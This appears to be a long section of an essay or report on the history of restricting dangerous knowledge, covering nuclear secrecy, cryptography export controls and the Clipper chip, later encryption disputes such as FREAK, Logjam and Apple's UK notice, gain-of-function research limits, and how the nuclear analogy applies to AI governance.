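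A CIA book review goes much further and calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet spying. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's 1946 forecast, made before it knew about Fuchs, that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Without the one or two years that the spies saved, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, within that range.

Soviet scientists still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and this seems to have limited them more than designing the bomb did. Pais retells a story in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's director, brought the plutonium for the first bomb to Stalin's office in 1949. Stalin asked how many more charges there were, and Kurchatov said there were none, because this was all the plutonium they had. If the story is accurate, the Soviet Union would still have spent years making the material even if it had had perfect drawings of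 the American bomb in 1945.

American secrecy therefore prolonged the monopoly only a little. Even if it had stopped every spy, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. The extra time would have been of little use for reaching an agreement on control, because talks had already failed, or for building a defence, because no good defence against an atomic bomb was possible. A delay may still have been valuable, since nobody knows whether Stalin would have behaved differently with a bomb in 1947, but supporters of secrecy had expected it to achieve much more.

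The espionage nevertheless convinced politicians that secret knowledge was the key to the bomb. But stolen secrets can also mislead. Pais remembered Oppenheimer saying, just after Fuchs's arrest, that he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, because the early ideas were so poor that they would set the Soviet project back several years.

### How the *Progressive* case collapsed

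The central idea of the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, was a better candidate for secrecy. Wellerstein considers it one of the few design ideas that could have substantially reduced the American lead if revealed, and says that someone could have given it away "on the back of a napkin". People who knew about the hydrogen bomb program were not always careful. In November 1949, a senator arguing for tighter secrecy on live television let slip that American scientists were working on a far more powerful weapon. In 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the design on an overnight train. Investigators took the carriage apart but never found the document.

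By 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article, the secret was nearly thirty years old. Morland had little training in physics and no security clearance. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopaedia articles, one of them by Teller. Judge Warren's order stopped the magazine from publishing, but the government abandoned the case about six months later.

By then, other people had uncovered the same kind of information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Then Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September 1979. An order against one magazine was now pointless, and the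 government dropped the case before an appeal court could rule. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

By suing, the government also broke its own "no comment" rule. Most readers could not have told whether an amateur's drawings were right, but the government's decision to go to court showed them that the drawings were close enough to the truth to be dangerous. Harris calls the wider pattern a high-stakes Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

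Warren had feared that the article would help a medium-sized nation build a hydrogen bomb faster. India claimed to have tested one in 1998 and North Korea in 2016, and nobody has shown that the article helped either. That counts against the restriction, but only weakly, because a government that had learned something useful from a magazine would be unlikely to admit it. The evidence against Warren's belief that an order could protect the secret is stronger. If a journalist, a lawyer's researcher and a programmer could all get close to it within a few months, a state with trained physicists probably could too.

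### Secrecy inside the government

Rules meant to keep the bomb secret from enemies also stopped American officials from telling each other about it. Groves counted only seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of the bomb by the end of the war. He and his colleagues worried about leaks, but they also feared that politicians would cut the project's funding if they learned its cost. Roosevelt did not tell his vice-president, Truman, who knew less about the bomb than Stalin did when he became president in April 1945.

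The problem continued after the war. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an online essay, reports that Truman and his senior advisers did not know the size of the American stockpile as it grew. In the 1950s Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force responsible for nuclear bombing, planned largely on its own. It withheld intelligence from outside analysts who thought its strategy was flawed, which let it dismiss their criticism as uninformed. By about 1960 the United States had some 18,000 nuclear weapons. Eisenhower learned that the plans were excessive but commissioned no study of the lasting environmental effects of carrying them out.

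Secrecy was only partly to blame. Military services compete for money whether or not their plans are secret, and fear of a Soviet attack also pushed the numbers up. But secrecy made it harder for people with different views to find the mistakes. The essay argues for sharing more among people who already have clearance, which would correct more errors while giving spies relatively few new targets.

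Oppenheimer had made a similar case at Los Alamos. Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that this would harm the work, and held regular meetings where division leaders discussed their problems. The meetings probably sped up the bomb's development, but they also made it easier for someone like Fuchs to learn about the whole project.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

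In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. Mark and Scher count nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built a few bombs but dismantled them. Kennedy was warning as well as forecasting, so the number may be low because governments listened to him.

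By 1980, 22 countries had nuclear power stations, but no more than eight had ever built a nuclear explosive. Ignorance cannot explain much of this difference, because many of the countries that had not built one had physicists and engineers who could have learned whatever they didn't already know. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a few young American physicists designed a credible bomb from public sources.

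Alliances probably did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because they reduced the number of countries that wanted them. West Germany and Japan had the industry to make a bomb but relied on American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave countries some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either, and required most of them to accept inspections. It did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

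Control of materials mattered most for governments that wanted a bomb anyway. Producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants, special equipment and time, which gives other governments a chance to notice and intervene. This safeguard has weakened since the Second World War, when uranium enrichment took enormous factories. Governments and companies later developed gas centrifuges, spinning machines that are cheaper and much easier to hide, and that serve civilian power stations as well as weapons programmes. The engineer Gernot Zippe greatly improved them in the Soviet Union, where he was a prisoner after the war, so American secrecy could not have prevented the improvement.

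Centrifuges also provide the best argument for secrecy. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and they helped Pakistan produce uranium for its bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Better security in the Netherlands would have slowed several programmes. The stolen designs were for producing the material, the step Churchill had emphasised in 1945, rather than for building the bomb itself.

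The United States could also trade its nuclear secrets. Britain gained access to restricted data on centrifuges in the 1960s, but in return it could not share or sell its technology without American consent. The British minister Tony Benn complained in his diary that the country was "absolutely tied hand and foot". The arrangement gave the United States influence over a friendly country's nuclear exports that it would not have had if the knowledge had been public.

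Wellerstein doubts that secrecy achieved much. He thinks export controls on hard-to-make components, diplomacy and treaties mattered more, and has said that if all the secrecy ended tomorrow, "the world would not measurably become more dangerous". He is probably right that secrecy did little to keep the basic design of a bomb from governments, but the centrifuge thefts suggest that he understates the value of keeping production methods secret. Secrecy may also matter more against terrorists, who cannot run a large research programme. Mark and Scher point out that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group possessing a nuclear weapon, and suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. This is weak evidence that secrecy helped, because a group without enriched uranium or plutonium would have failed even with a good design.

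Nobody can measure precisely how much each measure contributed, since most of them operated at the same time. Alliances and treaties probably contributed most, because they kept many capable countries from trying, with material controls close behind. Secrecy about production methods helped those controls work. Secrecy about bomb designs probably contributed least, although American law punishes revealing them as severely as revealing any other nuclear secret.

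### How far the nuclear analogy holds for AI

Researchers who apply this history to AI disagree about secrecy too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. In one, Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, although they probably helped later censorship to develop. Toby Ord concluded from the Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. A developer that relied on secrecy to hold its lead might therefore have very little time for safety research it had planned to do at the last moment. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warned that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and trust between rivals.

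Other researchers want to copy the control of nuclear materials. Advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and physical, so several proposals would control them much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to control uranium. Mark and Scher extend the comparison to ideas, writing that if chips are the new fissile material, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science". They see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

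The nuclear record supports controlling chips more than it supports classifying research, but the comparison with chips is imperfect. Each bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium. Training a powerful AI model takes a great many chips, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it and run it on far fewer. Critics in Hatz's review add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do much of the research, and that AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear programme. A government that restricted AI as broadly as the Act of 1946 restricted nuclear data would also restrict much ordinary business.

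Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can show which differences matter. One study in the review, for example, argues that the Soviet Union saw the failed plan of 1946 as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals are likely to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way.

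## Controlling the export of cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, nearly all the customers for good encryption were governments. Then banks and other businesses began sending valuable data between computers and needed much the same protection as generals and diplomats. For the next quarter of a century, American officials tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, mainly by controlling exports.

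Supporters of export controls made three claims. The first was that strong encryption would stop intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages and, as officials stressed later, would hinder the police. The second was that foreigners could not easily make good encryption themselves, so they would go without it if American companies did not sell it to them. The third was that selling them a weaker version would cost the United States little.

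An encrypted message does not hurt anyone by itself. Officials feared that the government would lose its existing ability to read intercepted messages, and they could not say publicly how valuable that ability was.

### Admiral Inman's warning

In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. British government mathematicians had already discovered it in secret. Work like Diffie and Hellman's worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

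Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the clashes that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. The society went ahead, but some professors presented their graduate students' papers to ensure their universities' legal backing. A Senate committee later found that the employee had acted on his own. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his new encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order about two months later, after protests.

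Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. But in 1979 he broke with his agency's tradition of silence to warn of a "very real and critical danger that unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would damage the government's ability to intercept messages and protect its own. He pointed out that the NSA would not still be in business if it did not at least occasionally break a foreign code. If American scholars published the weaknesses it exploited, foreign governments would improve their codes. Scholars might also work out the principles behind American cipher machines. Wallerstein notes that the NSA was then working on equipment meant to last until 2030, and that some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

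Inman suggested fairly strict limits on any new power to restrict publication. It would cover only a "central core" of information, the government would have to prove its case in court, and anyone who lost money would receive compensation. Few older restrictions on books had offered as much protection. His evidence was less convincing, because most people could not check it. In 1980 he told a congressional hearing that publications in the United States had already caused the country to lose vital information. He said that members of the House intelligence committee had seen the documented cases but that he could not describe them.

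Davida replied at the same hearing that in computer science there was often little difference between theory and application. With cheap microprocessors, someone could turn an abstract idea into an encryption machine almost overnight. If he was right, a government could not stop the machines without also stopping the ideas behind them.

A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's chief lawyer, looked for a compromise. They considered requiring authors to submit all papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, but rejected this partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Instead they recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of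 five, but nobody had to comply. Davida was the only member to vote against the plan, which he feared would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It had raised concerns about two and resolved them with the authors, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. So few objections suggest that most open research posed little threat, though authors who expected an objection may not have sent their papers. The physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 had also acted voluntarily, but they shared the government's fear of Germany, whereas many cryptographers doubted that the NSA's fears justified any restraint.

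### Munitions and 40-bit keys

Although the government had failed to control research, it could still control products. Encryption was on the munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods, so an exporter needed a separate licence for each customer. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that this suited software badly because approval could take months, and companies that sold through shops and resellers often did not know who the final customer would be. Under the law on military exports, it also did not matter whether the customer could buy an equally good product elsewhere.

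The export controls hardly seemed to matter in 1979, when American exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $1.8 million a year. But by the 1990s, a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but this was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse product. Many companies put weak encryption, or none, in everything they sold. The export rules therefore limited encryption inside the United States too, although Congress had never passed a law against it. Diffie and Landau think this domestic effect became at least as important to officials as the effect abroad.

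In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works. The table shows how long a machine that tests a billion keys a second would take to try every possible key.

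| Key length | Where it appeared | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit from 1992 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | American government standard of 1977 | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip, 1993 | 1.2 trillion trillion | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | Common demand by the late 1990s | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 11,000 billion billion years |

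A 128-bit key is about three times as long as a 40-bit key, but it takes roughly 300 trillion trillion times as long to find by trying every possible key. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Computers in 1992 were much slower than the machine in the table. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer would have needed about a month to break a 40-bit key, which was still too little protection for personnel records or product plans. But if enough people used 40-bit encryption, it could frustrate an intelligence agency such as the NSA, which has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording and could not spend even a few minutes on each one.

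The protection soon weakened. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, took three and a half hours to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 250 university computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

### PGP

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, and gave it away. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Someone put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a licence.

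While prosecutors were still presenting evidence to a grand jury, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not try to stop publication, and prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced the decision, since a trial would have made the government explain why someone could legally export the program on paper but not on a disk.

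In 1997 Zimmermann's company deliberately used the same exemption, printing a new version of the program in a set of books thousands of pages long. Volunteers in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, then released the program outside the United States. The export rules delayed the new version slightly but did not keep it from anyone.

### The Clipper chip and Blaze's flaw

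On 16 April 1993 the White House announced "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" that it said would also meet the needs of the police, the computing society ACM (1994) reported. The program's Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get the two halves from the agencies, decrypt the call's key and listen.

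Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way round this in 1994. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A caller could generate random blocks until one worked, which took less than an hour on average with the prototype Blaze tested. The caller could then use Clipper's strong encryption without giving the police a way to unlock it. The flaw showed that even the NSA could make a serious mistake when building government access into an encryption system, though it did not expose honest users to eavesdroppers.

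Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Diffie and Landau report that it had few buyers. Stronger encryption without government access was legal in the United States, so a careful criminal had no reason to buy a phone with a Clipper chip. Foreign customers had little reason to buy one because American agencies held the keys.

### What the courts held in *Bernstein* and *Junger*

The courts decided less in the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein's favour than popular accounts often suggest, and the main ruling for him lasted less than five months. Those accounts often say that he won a ruling that computer code is free speech and that this ended the export controls.

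As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that filled fewer than four printed pages. He wanted to show that the export rules were absurd. They restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, common tools that turn data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle could turn such a function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, a set of instructions in English, or an academic paper explaining the method. He sued in February 1995, and the department then said that the paper was not restricted.

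A district judge ruled in 1996 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but on narrower grounds. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Fletcher held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once a case reached the president, and no court could review a refusal.

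She did not hold that all software is speech, and she gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people want to use it rather than read it. One judge in the majority saw some validity in this view.

In September 1999 the court's chief judge, Hug, ordered a larger group of judges to rehear the case and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. In 2003 the district judge ruled that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new rules, according to Brausch's case history (*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016). Bernstein noted in a press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), that a government lawyer had told the court that officials would not enforce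 several parts of the new rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The rules counted posting them as an export because foreigners could download them. (The rules also counted giving software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the government extended this approach to AI models in June 2026.) In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Martin's opinion, unlike Fletcher's, was never withdrawn.

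But the court in Junger's case did not strike down the export rules. It held that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The court had too little evidence to decide whether national security outweighed free speech in this case, and it sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. No appeals court ruling that found the encryption controls unconstitutional is still in force.

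### The National Research Council and the end of the controls

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the subject. The council appointed sixteen experts, many of them former officials, and thirteen received security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to support the government. Instead, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel's report, concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". It recommended looser controls, including easy export of products with 56-bit keys.

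Inman had told critics in 1980 that they would understand the danger if they could see the secret evidence. Most of the Council's experts were cleared to see such evidence, and they concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without it. They also found that companies were reluctant to criticise the controls because they needed export licences from the same officials, so the government had probably heard too little about the costs.

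The Clinton administration relaxed its export controls slowly. In late 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the government recover keys. In September 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products more generally, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys. That December American diplomats persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But many Europeans suspected that American agencies were using their interception network to spy on European companies, and European governments became less willing to cooperate.

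In September 1999, the administration announced that it would change the rules itself, as a bill to end the controls was on its way to the House floor. From 14 January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single government review. Authors could put freely available source code online if they notified the government. Officials kept more control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks, which were the NSA's most important targets.

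Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change besides the courts. Volunteers in many countries were writing software together, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. The American armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, but the export rules discouraged companies from making secure ones. Officials had also increasingly defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. This led to proposals that suited the police, who want to read a suspect's messages with a court order, rather than the intelligence agencies, which want to search foreign traffic in bulk. The agencies therefore became less enthusiastic.

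### Could foreigners make their own encryption?

For much of the Cold War, many foreign governments could not make good encryption machines and had to buy them. More than a hundred bought from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned from 1970. It sold many of them machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. This is good evidence that foreign governments depended on a few suppliers, and that keeping them dependent gave the United States valuable intelligence.

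The claim aged badly once encryption became software. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong methods that American companies could not freely export. When Bruce Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey in 2016, they found 865 products worldwide, about two thirds of them foreign. In October 2000 the American government chose an encryption method designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to replace its 56-bit standard.

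Most foreigners had weaker encryption than a list of available products suggests. Few people buy software just for its security, and few add encryption to a program that comes without it. As long as American companies dominated the market for browsers and operating systems, the export limit determined how strong ordinary users' encryption was, even if a Finnish or Swiss company sold something stronger. The people most likely to seek out stronger products were those with something important to hide, including the governments and criminals that American officials most wanted to watch.

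### FREAK and Logjam

After 2000, companies no longer had to sell weak encryption, but they left the old export options in their software so it would still work with older programs. In 2015, researchers found two ways to exploit them.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the FREAK attack, which researchers in France and at Microsoft disclosed in March 2015, someone who controls the connection, for example on a café's wireless network, changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A website that still supports this sends back a public key of only 512 bits. (Public keys must be much longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key.) Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for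 it.

Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing time. Many websites kept using the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who broke it once could read and alter many visitors' connections. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Safari and the standard Android browser both had the programming error.

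An overlapping group of researchers disclosed the Logjam attack that May. It exploited a flaw in the rules for making secure connections, so it also worked against browsers without the error. It tricked the two sides into using an export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. Most of the vulnerable websites used the same 512-bit number. After about a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent were vulnerable.

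There are no well-documented thefts using either attack, so the known damage is mostly risk and the work of fixing millions of machines. Programmers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old options. But the weak methods were there because of the export rules. Officials who expected weaker exports to do little harm had not considered that the weak methods might outlast the rules. Americans were exposed too, and the researchers showed that FREAK worked against the NSA's public website.

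### What the delay was worth

Former officials can reasonably reply that the controls were only meant to delay the spread of cryptography abroad, so that the United States could read a great deal of foreign traffic in the meantime. Diffie and Landau, who campaigned against the controls, accept that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. Its value is hard to measure because most of the relevant intelligence is still secret.

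It is also unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000 that encryption still protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications, partly because it was hard to build into networks and was of little use to its first buyers. These problems remained after the government relaxed the rules. Encrypted connections did not account for most web browsing until about 2017, and WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages in 2016. Since widespread encryption took another fifteen years without the controls, they were probably not the main obstacle in the 1990s.

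The prediction that investigators would lose access eventually came true. American courts have published figures on encrypted wiretaps since 2001, and they reported no cases in which encryption kept investigators from reading what they intercepted until 2012, when there were four. By 2019 there were more than 400, out of about 3,200 authorised wiretaps. The true effect may be larger, because investigators may not request wiretaps they expect to be useless.

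The FBI claimed that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, but later admitted that it had counted many of them more than once. The *Washington Post* put the number between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators have gained other sources of evidence, such as location records and data stored online, as well as tools for breaking into phones. Many can learn more about a suspect than their predecessors could in 1990, but this does not help when the only evidence is in an encrypted message.

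The controls look fairly reasonable for the 1970s, when there were few private users to harm and many foreign governments depended on a handful of suppliers. They are much harder to defend after 1996, because by then the government's own advisers had concluded they did more harm than good and anyone abroad could download PGP.

### Salt Typhoon and Apple's encrypted backups

Governments now argue less about who may have encryption and more about whether companies must give police a way around it, often called lawful access. Police want to read a suspect's messages with a warrant, as they could once listen to a phone line. Most security researchers reply that a company cannot build a way in that only honest governments will use.

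Critics of built-in government access to encryption find their best evidence in the phone network. A 1994 American law required phone companies to make their systems capable of being wiretapped. In late 2024, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for China, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. The hackers obtained the private communications of some people in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which could show China which of its agents the Americans were watching. The federal cybersecurity agency then advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messages, which the company carrying them cannot read.

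The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and they could have stolen unencrypted calls and messages even if the network had no built-in wiretapping. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for encryption than for the claim that every form of lawful access must fail. But a system that lets the police search communications in one place is an obvious target for spies.

In Britain the dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that encrypts a user's online backups with keys kept on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read them even if a court orders it to. In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to press reports collected in Tsai's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026), the order covered Apple's users worldwide. Apple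 refused to build a way in. In February it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain (Six Colors, *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand*, 2026) and told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off.

American software companies in the 1990s often sold the weaker product to everyone because making two versions was too expensive. Apple, by contrast, could switch off one feature in one country, so the British order mainly weakened protection for people in Britain. The government later narrowed its demand to British users, and *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple challenged this too. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate complaint that the organization brought in March 2025 with the campaign group Liberty and two others.

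For almost two years the government refused to confirm that the notice existed, arguing that doing so would harm national security. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance and security cases, rejected that argument and confirmed the notice's existence (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and its contents are still secret. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a full hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. Apple's customers outside Britain can still turn the feature on.

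## Restricting research that could start a pandemic

Gain-of-function research changes an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines before an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that a few of these experiments could start a pandemic.

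The definition is broad enough to include adapting a flu virus to grow well in hens' eggs, which vaccine makers do routinely. The dispute is mostly about experiments that might produce a virus that is both deadly and easy to catch. People who want to restrict these experiments argue that such a virus could spread around the world, that the chance of it getting out is too high to accept, and that safer research would bring most of the same benefits.

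A dangerous virus could get out because a laboratory worker catches it, or because someone deliberately makes it from a published account. The U.S. government's July 2026 policy distinguishes biosafety, which means preventing accidental infection and release, from biosecurity, which means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release.

A measure that helps prevent laboratory accidents may do nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, and vice versa. Sealed rooms and filtered air do not stop a reader from copying a published method, although the reader would also need laboratory skills that no paper fully conveys. Removing the method from a paper does not protect workers who have already used it. Biosafety rules therefore have to apply before an experiment begins, while limits on publication can wait until there is something to publish.

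### The pause of 1974 and Asilomar

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown the danger was real.

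About 150 people, including lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to let most of the work resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines for the scientists it funded.

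Starting in 1979, the NIH relaxed the guidelines because researchers had tested the danger. Two NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut, and nobody had fallen ill from the work. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed no advance approval.

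The guidelines caused some inconvenience in the meantime. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to work on the human insulin gene, because the American rules required the highest level of containment. A rival group at Genentech used synthetic DNA, for which the rules were less strict, and produced human insulin first. It went on sale in 1982, so any delay was probably short.

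The original fear turned out to be exaggerated, but the pause was justified at the time. It was brief, the scientists who imposed it were giving up their own experiments, and once researchers had better evidence, the NIH relaxed the guidelines that had replaced it. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. A voluntary agreement among university scientists could not have stopped the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons but was then building a secret programme to improve them through genetic engineering.

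Later versions of the 1976 guidelines are still in force. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft replacement that would extend them to all biological hazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research", according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections by 2011, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. It rarely spread between people. That September the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his team in Rotterdam had produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The NIH had helped fund both studies, and the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

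The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never given such advice before and had no power to enforce it.

The advice was hard to follow because health officials in countries with bird flu might need the missing details to recognise a dangerous strain, and nobody had a system for sharing them with only those officials. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting of 22 people, mostly flu specialists, recommended full publication after a delay.

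The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers. By then, Fouchier had explained that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died, contrary to what many people had assumed. Members also heard more about how the results could help surveillance. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who runs the Minnesota centre, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

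The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence, because it regarded sending the manuscript to an American journal as exporting dual-use technology, much as the State Department had once regarded Daniel Bernstein's encryption program. Fouchier thought the European exemption for basic research covered him, but he applied under protest and received a licence in April. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether such papers need a licence.

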